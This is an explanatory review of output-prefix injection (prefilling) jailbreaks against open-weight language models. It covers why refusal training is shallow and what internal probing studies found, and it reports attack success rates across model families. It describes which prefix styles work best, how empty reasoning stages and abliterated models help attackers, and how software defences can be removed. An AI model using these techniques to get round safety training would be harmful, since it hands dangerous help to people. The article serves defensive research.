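# Defending open-weight language models against output-prefix injection

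## What output-prefix injection is and who is able to prevent it

Output-prefix injection, also known as prefilling, is a way of getting a language model to answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. The attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, without changing the request. The model continues from those words, often giving the harmful answer. The attack matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run. A company that serves a model over the internet can reject any request that includes a prewritten opening, but a developer who has published the weights cannot, because the model runs on other people's computers.

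### How a chat model writes a reply

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

Conversations work the same way. Developers train a model on a huge body of text and then on text laid out as messages, but a chat "is still just a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library. The chat template, a set of formatting rules, adds structure by wrapping each message in special tokens that show who wrote it and where it ends. Different models use different special tokens, even when they descend from the same base model, and a model given the wrong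 ones performs far worse.

Most templates mark the start of the model's reply, called the response turn, with special tokens known as the assistant header. Hugging Face warns that without this header, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. So only the tokens indicate whose turn it is, and a token that someone typed after the header is the same input to the model as one it generated there.

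Developers then train the model to refuse harmful requests, using example replies and human preferences between replies. The resulting refusals are very uniform. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A Gemma model from Google began with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases. Both models are old, but they show that refusal training changes the probabilities of the next token, very visibly for the first few tokens in the response turn, and does not add a separate check that a request has to pass.

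### The attack defined

Let x be the request and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on the tokens of the reply. At step t the model supplies a probability distribution over the next token, given the request and everything in the reply so far:

P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Normally the software samples the first token from P(y₁ | x), the second from P(y₂ | x, y₁), and so on. In the attack, as Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define it, the user skips the first k of these draws and fixes the tokens to a sequence ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ of his own choosing. This sequence is the forced prefix. The model's first free token is then

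yₖ₊₁ ~ P( · | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

where the sign ~ means "sampled from". The function P is the same in both cases, and so are the weights and the request. Only the text to the right of the bar has changed.

Without a forced prefix, the model produces a reply made of the opening ŷ and a continuation z with probability P(ŷ | x) × P(z | x, ŷ). Refusal training can make this product tiny just by making the first factor tiny. A forced prefix sets the first factor to one, so any remaining protection has to come from the second.

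Suppose a user asks a model to compare three varieties of apple. The model might well open with a friendly sentence and continue in paragraphs. But if the user places the header row of a table, with columns for name, taste and best use, directly after the assistant header, the model fills in the table, even though the user didn't ask for one, because a header row is most likely to be followed by another row. An attacker does the same with a harmful request and an opening that implies the model has already agreed to help.

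*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) numbers positions across the whole conversation rather than within the reply alone. Position a is in the assistant header, the response turn begins at p, and free generation begins at p + k. At position a, the model has processed the entire request but none of the attacker's prefix, so a defence can look there to see how the model would have reacted to the request on its own. The forced prefix is k tokens long. It may be a short phrase of agreement or a deep prefix, which runs to hundreds or thousands of tokens and already contains part of a harmful answer.

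### Why common software offers the feature

Programmers routinely force prefixes for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for customers of its Claude models, recommended the technique for skipping preambles, keeping a character consistent in role-play, and enforcing data formats such as JSON, where a single opening brace was enough to make the model start with the data. People who test models also use it. lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat templates* describes a setting that starts every reply with "The answer is:" so that the model answers immediately. Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* describes the same feature in a commercial service.

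The programs that people use to run downloaded models also support it. vLLM's manual, *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, lists an option that leaves the last message open so that the model continues it. The "Continue" button in llama.cpp's web interface does the same, according to *server, webui*, a note on a change to the code. One of Hugging Face's tools does this automatically if the last message carries the assistant's label, because it treats that message as a prefix.

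The attack uses a documented software feature as documented and exploits no bug. The same setting can start the model's output with a table header or with a false agreement to cause harm. Removing the feature would inconvenience many honest users and do little to stop attackers, since anyone who holds the weights can feed the model any sequence of tokens directly.

### From priming attacks to a call for defences

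Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) first treated this feature as an attack, in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker could write in the user's turn but not after it. Making a model open its reply with agreement therefore took an automated search for text to add to the request, which could take one to two hours per request. Vega and colleagues pointed out that this assumption is unnecessary when the model runs on the attacker's own machine. They required only that the attacker can get a next-token prediction for any input, and expected that a person could then write a suitable opening for the reply in under a minute.

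Researchers established the method before they settled on a name for it. Qi and colleagues described "prefilling attacks" in 2024 and treated them as one symptom of a general weakness in refusal training. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared positions and found that a simple, readable snippet at the start of the output worked much better than adversarial text at the end of the input. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) introduced the phrase "output-prefix injection" in *Sockpuppetting* and called for defences against it, particularly in open-weight models. Struppek and colleagues at the research institute FAR.AI made the same appeal to developers after the largest test of the attack to date.

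*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 unsolved technical problems in the field and reports only limited research on safety tools made for open-weight models.

### Who controls the loop

Whether anyone can block a forced prefix depends on who runs the loop that builds the reply. Vega and colleagues recognized this at the outset. An application is safe from the attack if it accepts only the user's message and formats it on a server the user cannot reach, whether its model is open or closed.

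A closed provider can always prevent output-prefix injection, though it may choose not to. For some years Anthropic let customers write the start of Claude's replies, and Qi and colleagues identified that interface as a weak point in 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, launched in February 2026, no longer accepted such openings, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026). The entry gives no reason, so the change may not have been a safety measure, but it shows that a closed provider only has to stop accepting these openings. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis advise every closed provider to sanitise or forbid what users put in the response turn. Closed providers can also monitor usage, limit the rate of requests and revoke accounts, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes.

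The developer can do none of this after publishing the weights. Users can copy, retrain, host or share the model without the developer's knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the developer's inability to monitor use or withdraw access among the distinctive properties of such a release.

Many people who use an open-weight model rent it from a hosting company instead of downloading it. The host is then in the same position as a closed provider, and the developer has to rely on the host's choices. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, describes a similar problem. A host may let its customers attach their own standing instructions to every prompt, and careless handling of these could let customers get round the models' guardrails. Forced prefixes raise the same difficulty, and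 the host's software can make it worse. The change to llama.cpp mentioned above lets a flag in the incoming request switch prefilling on, whatever the server's own prefilling option is set to. A host that runs llama.cpp and wants to forbid forced prefixes would have to strip the flag from requests before they reach the server.

### Where a defence can live, and what an attacker can change

The developer can build a defence into the weights by training the model to refuse even when its output starts with a forced prefix. Every downloaded copy includes this defence.

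The defense may instead be part of the software that runs the model, as with Yang and colleagues' J-Anchor. It measures the model's internal signals of harmfulness and refusal at the assistant header, before the forced prefix begins, then restores the refusal signal wherever it fades during the prefix and the reply. The method needs no retraining and doesn't change the weight file, so a user who runs that file without the extra code has an undefended model.

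A hosting company can also build the defence into its service by rejecting forced prefixes or by passing each reply through a guard model, a separate model that classifies text as harmful or harmless. This protects the public from the host's customers but not from people who run their own copy of the model.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis conclude that defences for open-weight models must largely be internal to the model. The better reason for this comes from Struppek and colleagues, who point out that a user who runs the model locally can disable any input or output filter. One of Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's own reasons is that such filters offer limited protection against an attack on the model's own output. That reason seems weak in principle, since a filter that checks the finished reply will check the harmful text no matter who wrote the reply's first words.

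A defence's value therefore depends on what the attacker can and will alter. The simplest attack is to write the opening of the model's output and change nothing else. *INSEP* (2026), a study of defences against weight editing, describes this attack as involving no edit to the weights. Defences in the weights and in the software both remain in place, even if the attacker reads the weights to search for a more effective opening, as Dotsinski and Eustratiadis do in the attack their paper is named after.

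An attacker with somewhat more skill can change the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists removing protective code among the ordinary ways to strip safeguards from an open-weight model. The smallest such change is trivial, because vLLM lets users send their own chat template with a request. This attacker can remove any defence in the software, leaving only what the developer trained into the weights.

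The most capable attacker changes the model's weights, either by further training or by abliteration, an edit that removes the internal direction on which refusal largely depends. No defence is certain to survive this, so what matters is how difficult the change is. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that skilled developers can make it with a single computing node and public tools.

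Anyone who downloads a model is free to do all of these things. The three attackers differ in effort and skill, and a developer cannot release the weights to one of them and withhold them from another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, which is a reason to value a defence that stops only the attacker who writes an opening. Such a defence forces him to learn how to edit a model or find one that someone else has already edited. Finding one may not be hard. Struppek and colleagues composed most of their forced prefixes with an abliterated version of Google's Gemma 3 that was already publicly available.

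## Why a few forced words undo refusal training

According to Qi and colleagues, forced prefixes work because refusal training mainly changes how a model begins a reply. After the first few tokens, an aligned model, which has gone through refusal training, continues in much the same way as its base model, the earlier version that has learned only to predict text. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

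### Measuring how deep refusal training goes

To measure the effect, they paired their 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers, which they generated with a jailbroken version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ran each answer through both models and compared the predictions at every position. Let a(v) be the probability that the aligned model assigns to token v at position t, given the request and the first t − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. Let b(v) be the base model's probability for the same token in the same place. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at position t is

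KLₜ = Σ a(v) × log( a(v) / b(v) )

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions move apart.

For the Llama 2 and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues tested, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5. Assuming natural logarithms, a typical token from the aligned model was at first about six times as likely under the aligned model as under the base model, and later only about 1.6 times as likely. Because the answers in these tests are harmful from the start, the later tokens show the model in the same position as after a forced prefix, with a harmful answer already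 under way and refusal training having little effect on the next word.

A few forced tokens at the start of a response can be enough to remove a refusal or create one, as we would expect if refusal depends on the opening. When Qi and colleagues forced the first five tokens of a harmful answer on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack succeeded on 42.1% of requests. Forcing forty tokens raised this only to 57.0%, so most of the damage came from the first five. They also created refusals by making base models open with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma's. These models had no refusal training, but their pretraining on text was enough for them to continue the apology.

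Bach and colleagues tested whether the attack exploits the aligned model's resemblance to the base model later in the reply, which a divergence curve alone cannot show. At each step they penalised the tokens that the base model preferred more strongly than the aligned model did, and the success rate of four-token prefixes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 47.5% to 0.2%. This supports the explanation, but the penalty also raised the divergence to between 6 and 10, several times higher than ordinary alignment produces anywhere in the reply.

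### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the examples models learn from. People who write replies for training do not naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. Later in training, developers score the model's own replies. Once the model opens nearly all its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, harmful openings rarely come up, so training rarely penalises what would have followed them.

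Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the later words of an example refusal teach the model little. Training corrects a model most where it predicts badly. A base model predicts the start of a refusal badly, but after a few tokens the rest is easier to predict, so there is less to correct. They prove that training is shallow in this way for an idealised base model that becomes almost certain of every next token. The real models they measured levelled off at probabilities nearer one half, so the proof describes a tendency rather than an exact result.

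Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion by another route, for training that scores whole replies for harm. Let Hₜ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first t tokens. The training signal at position t is, on average over the openings that the model generates,

Cov( Hₜ , ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

The second term is the change in the weights that would make the token yₜ more likely. The covariance measures whether choosing that token goes with more or less harm. After "I cannot", nearly every next token leads to a harmless reply, so the choice makes almost no difference to the expected harm. The covariance is therefore close to zero, and training barely changes the model's predictions there. Young calls the point where the harm is determined the harm horizon, and proves that positions beyond it receive no training signal.

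If this is right, more data and longer training of the usual kind will not help. But Young infers the divergence curve from the training signal by treating each position as if it had its own parameters. A real model uses the same weights at every position, so training on openings can also affect later text, which may be why the measured curves level off above zero.

The remedy has to change the training data or what training rewards. Qi and colleagues propose adding examples in which a harmful opening is followed by a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains the model to write an assessment of the request, ending in a decision token, before it answers. The divergence from the untrained model then spreads across the assessment, peaks around the decision and fades afterwards, so the shape of the curve depends on how the model is trained.

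### The model still registers the request as harmful

The divergence curve compares two models' predictions, so it doesn't show what happens inside a model during the attack. The most detailed evidence on that comes from *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026). Forcing replies to begin with a short phrase of agreement cut refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and from 100% to 15% on Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model with heavy safety training. Kwon counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which could mistake an evasive or garbled reply for compliance. This does not seem to have inflated the result much, since in a closer check of 50 replies from the Qwen model, 48 did not refuse, and 45 of those contained coherent harmful content.

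Kwon also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, to score how harmful a request is from 0 to 1. The probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt. Harmful requests that the Qwen model answered under attack scored 0.975 on average. Harmful requests that it refused without the attack scored 0.966, and harmless ones scored 0.055.

An injected prefix cannot change how the model processes the request, as Kwon points out. In models of this kind, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at any position depend only on the tokens up to that position. The prompt comes before the prefix, so the activations at its last token are identical with and without the attack. Beyond this guarantee, Kwon discovered that the model forms a strong signal of harm and then complies anyway.

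The harm signal also pushes the model towards refusal, but a strong prefix outweighs it. When Kwon used a milder prefix, the Qwen model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29, and the strength of the harm signal predicted which requests it refused somewhat better than chance (an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). *HARC* (2026) reports a compatible finding for Llama-3.1-8B, in which the internal directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers. It hypothesizes that some attacks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is present.

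### Which part of the reply matters

If the harm signal is present at the prompt but loses its influence in the reply, putting it back into the reply should restore some refusals. Kwon took the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and added it at chosen positions within a window covering the forced prefix and the next 18 tokens.

| Where Kwon added the harm signal | Refusal of harmful requests |
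|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| Whole window | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Onset token only | 9% |

Adding the signal to the first half of the response accounts for all of the recovery in refusals, and adding it to a single token is not enough. This refines the idea that refusal depends entirely on the first token or two. However, the first half includes the forced prefix, and when Kwon added the signal only to tokens the model had generated, refusal stayed at 3% or below. Some of the recovery also comes from the disturbance itself, regardless of the signal's content. In a related run, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, and random directions of the same size restored 14% on average.

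Adding a fuller signal worked better. Kwon averaged the model's activations early in the reply with and without the attack, then added the difference between the two averages to its activations during the first half of replies to new requests. Refusal rose to 74%, while a random change of the same size restored no refusals. The model could still refuse at this point in the reply, but the prefix had put it in a state where it didn't.

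### Ordinary continuation or a disabled safeguard

The prefix might switch off a safety mechanism that would otherwise produce a refusal, or the model might simply continue the prefix as it would any other text.

Kwon began by blocking the model's attention to the prefix during the first nine steps of generation, which raised refusal from 3% to 24%. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt, which restored almost no refusals. The estimated effect was 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 30). Blocking attention to the prefix later in the reply had no effect. The intervention could not affect the first generated token, which the model computes at the last token of the prefix, so the experiment shows what sustains the harmful answer but doesn't explain how it starts.

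This result fits both explanations. A safety mechanism might have recovered once the prefix stopped suppressing it, or the model might have lost the text it was continuing. To separate them, Kwon repeated the experiment on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has had no safety training. The same cut reduced harmful content from 64% of replies to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. On the 7-billion-parameter base model, the cut reduced it from 68% to 30%, while the control left it at 66%. A base model has no refusal mechanism for the prefix to switch off, yet its harmful answers depend on the prefix in the same way. Kwon concludes that the prefix works mainly through ordinary continuation. Unlike the base model, the aligned model often refuses after the cut.

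The base-model control does not rule out that the prefix also suppresses refusal to some extent. Kwon measured where the lost probability went when the cut made the harmful continuation less likely. In the aligned model, 24% of it moved to the opening words of a refusal, compared with 3% in the base model. Safety training has evidently added some tendency to refuse, but the measurement doesn't show whether the prefix had been suppressing that tendency or whether refusal is just the model's next most likely continuation.

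Other results favour the continuation account. When Kwon followed a harmful request with a forced opening that promised a poem, the model almost never refused, but it went along with that opening and gave no harmful instructions. Lyu and colleagues placed a short harmful passage partway through a refusal and had Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B continue from there. The models gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026), which examines individual attention heads during a related attack, also describes a conflict between a model's tendency to continue text and its safety training.

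If the model is only continuing text, the prefix does not switch off a safeguard that a developer could protect. The defence has to make the model break off a passage it would otherwise complete, without spoiling the coherence that makes it useful. Lyu and colleagues' result shows that protecting the opening alone will not be enough.

### How far the evidence reaches

Kwon ran the full set of internal experiments on only two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini. The results were less clear-cut at seven billion parameters, where the aligned Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24% of requests under the attack. Cutting attention to the prefix did not raise that figure, but it eliminated the harmful content in the remaining replies. The base-model result held at that size. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates in the largest open-weight models.

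The harmful requests came mainly from one dataset, AdvBench, and the probe's scores depend on the dataset. It gave AdvBench requests an average score of about 0.97, but gave differently worded harmful requests from another test set, XSTest, only 0.49. Training the probe on a second source as well raised the XSTest score to 0.89, but also raised the rate of false alarms on harmless requests that sound dangerous from 12% to 64%. This dependence on the dataset does not affect the comparison between answered and refused requests, since both groups come from AdvBench, but it would affect a practical detector.

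### What a monitor of the prompt can and cannot do

The prefix cannot change the activations over the prompt, so a monitor that reads only those activations gives the same result whether or not the user has forced an opening. J-Anchor relies on the same property. Kwon's probe flagged every harmful AdvBench request under attack and none of a set of ordinary instructions. As Kwon says, this is less impressive than it sounds, because the attack doesn't change the probe's input. The figures measure how well the probe separates AdvBench requests from ordinary ones, and the XSTest scores suggest that it would do much worse on requests in general.

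Checking the prompt is also an old idea. Guard models that classify the user's request have the same immunity and the same blind spots. An attacker can rewrite the request to change the monitor's input, or introduce the harmful subject in the prefix so that the prompt contains nothing for it to detect. A user can also remove the monitor, like any other defence in the software, by running the weights without it.

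### A test on diffusion language models

The models discussed so far write from left to right, so the first token in the reply is also the first one generated. Diffusion language models instead start from a reply made entirely of blanks and fill it in over many steps, in principle in any order, using the text on both sides of each blank. If the first words matter because of their position, a diffusion model should share the weakness. Text forced into the middle before generation begins should also be dangerous if the first words matter because they come first in time.

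Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, forced phrases into replies by the diffusion model LLaDA-8B at the 1st, 40th, 80th, 120th and 160th token. The later the phrase appeared, the better the attack worked. With a phrase at the start, the model often began by agreeing but soon returned to a refusal. With a phrase in the middle, it might begin by refusing and then abandon the refusal to fit the forced phrase. Xie and colleagues concluded that the middle of the reply matters more than the start. But they used phrases of agreement at the start and phrases from the middle of a set of instructions elsewhere, so the wording may explain the difference.

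Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, used the same phrase at every position and found the opposite order. On LLaDA, the attack succeeded 93.9% of the time at the start of the reply and 29.7% of the time three quarters of the way through. On a second model, Dream, the figures were 74.1% and 5.1%. Without a forced phrase, both models gave harmful answers less than 2% of the time. The two studies also used different requests and judges, but the second is the better test of position. Later positions clearly matter in diffusion models, but the claim that they matter more than early ones now looks doubtful.

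The continuation account fits these results better than the emphasis on the first few tokens does. In both studies, the model made the rest of its reply consistent with the text that was already fixed, wherever that text appeared. Xie and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that an attacker who can only write prompts has trouble controlling the middle of a reply. Their automated search succeeded 33% of the time for the first token and 2% for the thirtieth. This difficulty does not protect open-weight models, because a user who runs the model can insert text anywhere in the reply.

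Kwon's argument about the prompt does not apply to diffusion models either. It requires each token to attend only to earlier tokens, but a diffusion model uses context from both directions, so forced text in the reply can change the activations over the prompt. A monitor for such a model would have to process the prompt separately, before any reply text is added.

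## How exposed current open-weight models are

Forced prefixes work on every major family of open-weight models that researchers have tested. The broadest evidence comes from the FAR.AI study that Struppek and colleagues published in February 2026, which covers 50 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Z.ai. Given enough attempts, the attack got 43 of the models to give harmful answers to more than 90% of requests, and the lowest rate for any model was about 70%. Two recent models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next Thinking, resisted some versions of the attack better, apparently because they reason before they answer.

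### How the tests worked

The main requests came from ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each request, Struppek and colleagues prepared 23 kinds of forced prefix, from a bare phrase of agreement to deliberately garbled text, with five variants of each. This gave 115 attempts per request and more than 20,000 attacked replies per model.

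Two guard models judged the replies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored each reply from 0 to 5 on how much it would help someone carry out the request. A reply counted as a success if it scored at least 4, the score for detailed guidance that is likely to work. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labelled each reply harmful or harmless. Neither model was shown the forced prefix, so the attacker's own words could not count towards a success. The study's main figures count a reply only if it scored at least 4 and was labelled harmful.

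This test is stricter than Kwon's search for stock refusal phrases, because a model that continues from the prefix but gives only a vague answer does not count as broken. But a "success" may still not give an attacker real help. Nobody checked whether the instructions were correct, since that would take sensitive expertise, and most requests called for general information rather than help with a difficult technical step. The researchers read some replies themselves and found that the judges had wrongly marked a few as successes and a few as failures, too few to change the overall pattern.

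### One attempt, five attempts or 115

Struppek and colleagues report two success rates for each model. Let S(r, a, v) equal 1 if variant v of prefix kind a obtains a harmful answer to request r, and 0 if it does not. The two rates are

best single kind = the maximum, over all kinds a, of the share of requests r with S(r, a, v) = 1 for at least one v

any kind = the share of requests r with S(r, a, v) = 1 for at least one a and v

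The best-single-kind rate describes an attacker who knows which kind of prefix works best on a given model and tries five wordings of it. The any-kind rate describes one who tries all 115 prefixes and keeps the best answer, which requires telling good answers from bad ones. A novice asking about a weapon may find that hard.

The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose that each attempt on some model succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The chance that at least one of 115 succeeds is

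1 − 0.95¹¹⁵ ≈ 0.997

A model that withstands 95% of attacks would have an any-kind rate of 99.7%, and a reader who saw only the second figure would think the model had no defences.

Real attempts are not independent, however. A model may refuse reliably on one topic and rarely on another, and five variants of the same idea tend to fail together. If request r has its own chance of success pᵣ on each attempt, the expected any-kind rate is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵣ)¹¹⁵ over all requests. This cannot exceed the rate computed from the average pᵣ, and it may be far lower. In the extreme case, 5% of requests succeed every time and the rest never do, so the single-attempt rate and the any-kind rate are both 5%.

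A test of plain requests, without forced prefixes, gives an idea of how much repeated attempts raise the success rate. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the evaluation company Arena gave 735 dangerous requests from real conversations to 15 open-weight models working as agents, and ran each request five times. The most compliant model, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of single runs. It complied at least once on 68.3% of requests, well below the roughly 95% expected if the runs were independent.

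A high any-kind rate also means little without a baseline, so the researchers sent each request 115 times with no prefix. To get a baseline for the best-single-kind rate, they divided these replies into 23 groups of five and took the most successful group.

### Results by model family

Some of the models write out their reasoning before they answer, and for most of these the prefix came at the start of the reasoning. The table gives ClearHarm results for the largest or most recent model in each family. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b appears twice because leaving its reasoning empty completely changed the outcome.

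| Model | No prefix, 5 tries | No prefix, 115 tries | Best single kind | Any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct (Meta) | 23.5% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 44.1% | 81.0% | 88.3% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
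| Qwen3-Next Instruct (Alibaba) | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking (Alibaba) | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prefix in reasoning stage | 0.6% | 0.6% | 17.3% | 25.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning stage left empty | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |

For DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama models, the any-kind rate exaggerates the prefix's effect, because asking 115 times without a prefix would also get most of the answers. The best-single-kind rate is more informative for these models. On Llama 3.1 405B, it was 91.1% with five tries, compared with 23.5% for five tries without a prefix.

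A model's record on plain requests is a poor guide to its resistance to forced prefixes. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next Instruct are the more worrying cases. Each refused more than 90% of the requests on all 115 plain attempts, but complied with nearly 90% of them when a single kind of prefix was used.

Thirteen of the 50 models are base models, which allows a check on the idea that refusal training has little effect once a harmful reply is under way. If that is right, a forced prefix should make an aligned model about as compliant as its base version. The two versions of Llama 3.1 405B were about equally compliant under attack. The best single kind of prefix succeeded on 91.1% of requests with the aligned version and 89.9% with the base version, and at least one kind succeeded on 97.2% and 98.3%, respectively. Refusal training made a clear difference only without a prefix, when 115 tries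 succeeded on 67.0% of requests with the aligned version and 95.0% with the base version.

The results do not depend much on ClearHarm's focus on weapons. Struppek and colleagues repeated the tests with StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests about disinformation, hate, illegal goods, crime, sexual content and violence. The any-kind rates for the models in the table were between 90% and 97%, with two exceptions. Qwen3-Next Thinking had a rate of 79.6%, and gpt-oss-120b had a rate of 18.5% when the prefix was in its reasoning stage.

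### Larger models are not safer

Larger models do not seem to notice that something is wrong with their own opening words, even though they understand requests better than smaller models do. Size did help with ordinary refusals in the Llama 3.1 family, where the success rate of 115 plain requests fell from 93.3% on the 8-billion-parameter model to 81.0% on the 70-billion one and 67.0% on the 405-billion one. With forced prefixes, the any-kind rates for the same three models were 98.3%, 98.3% and 97.2%.

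Rates this close to 100% could hide a real difference between models, because 115 attempts may overwhelm both strong and weak defences. But the success rate of the best single kind of attack was only slightly lower for the same three models, at 93.3%, 93.3% and 91.1%. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, resistance to the best single kind of attack did not consistently improve with model size. The success rate fell from 81.6% for the smallest model to 55.3% at 14 billion parameters and 53.1% at 30 billion, but was 81.6% again at 32 billion.

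Among Alibaba's Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, the larger ones were more vulnerable. The any-kind rate rose from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 77.7% at 30 billion and 84.4% at 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues suggest that a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which only part of the network processes each token, may be the cause. This explanation looks weak because the Instruct versions of the two larger models have the same architecture and sizes, yet both had an any-kind rate of 96.6%. Training is a more likely cause of the difference, and the researchers also conclude that vulnerability depends more on training than on the number of parameters.

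### Generic and request-specific openings

The simplest forced prefix is a phrase of agreement that would fit any request. In Kwon's experiments, one such short phrase removed almost all of a small model's refusals. Struppek and colleagues tried generic agreement on six large recent models and got harmful answers to only 19.6% of requests on average, even with five variants to choose from. Stricter scoring explains some of the difference, but developers also seem to have made this simplest version of the attack less reliable.

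Agreement that named the subject of the request did much better, at 47.1%. The three most successful kinds, which were more elaborate, averaged between 67% and 74%. Kinds that broke up the text with reversed words, stray punctuation or emojis did badly.

This ordering makes sense if a forced prefix works mainly through ordinary continuation. Many continuations are plausible after a generic agreement, including a reversal. An opening that already addresses a particular subject is most likely to be followed by more on that subject. Garbled text gives the model little to continue.

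The ordering also matters for how researchers should test defences. Generic agreement mostly fails as an attack already, so using it alone is a weak test of a defence. The average also conceals differences between models, since some kinds of prefix worked well on one model and hardly at all on another. A defence that stops the most effective kind in one study may not stop others.

### Reasoning as a partial defence

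A reasoning stage could protect a model in a way that ordinary refusal training does not. The model can reason about the request before it answers, and may reach a refusal even if someone else wrote the first few words. Whether it does depends on what it has learned to reason about.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason about safety rules, using a method it calls deliberative alignment. The developer starts with written rules on what the model may and may not help with. A model with these rules in its prompt generates examples in which it works out which rule applies to a request, then answers or refuses. The developer removes the rules from the prompts and trains a new model on the examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a judge model, given the rules, scores as compliant.

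Let c be the text of the reasoning and y the final answer. The probability of the answer is

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(y | x, c)

where the sum runs over every possible c. Training of this kind makes it very likely that the reasoning about a harmful request will conclude that the rules forbid it, and it makes a refusal very likely after such a conclusion. But a user who runs the model can fix c, just as he can fix the first words of the answer. If he leaves it empty, the model answers from P(y | x, empty c), and the training has had little occasion to shape that distribution.

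The results for gpt-oss-120b fit this account closely. With prefixes in the reasoning stage, the any-kind rate was 25.1%. Struppek and colleagues read the replies and found that the model usually explained briefly why it could not help, then refused. With the reasoning stage empty and the prefixes in the final answer, the rate was 100%. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b had similar rates, 25.7% and 99.4%.

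The effect of missing reasoning is also visible without any forced opening in the answer. These are the shares of requests for which 115 plain attempts obtained a harmful reply:

| Model | Reasoning intact | Reasoning skipped |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.6% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.9% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 83.2% | 14.0% |

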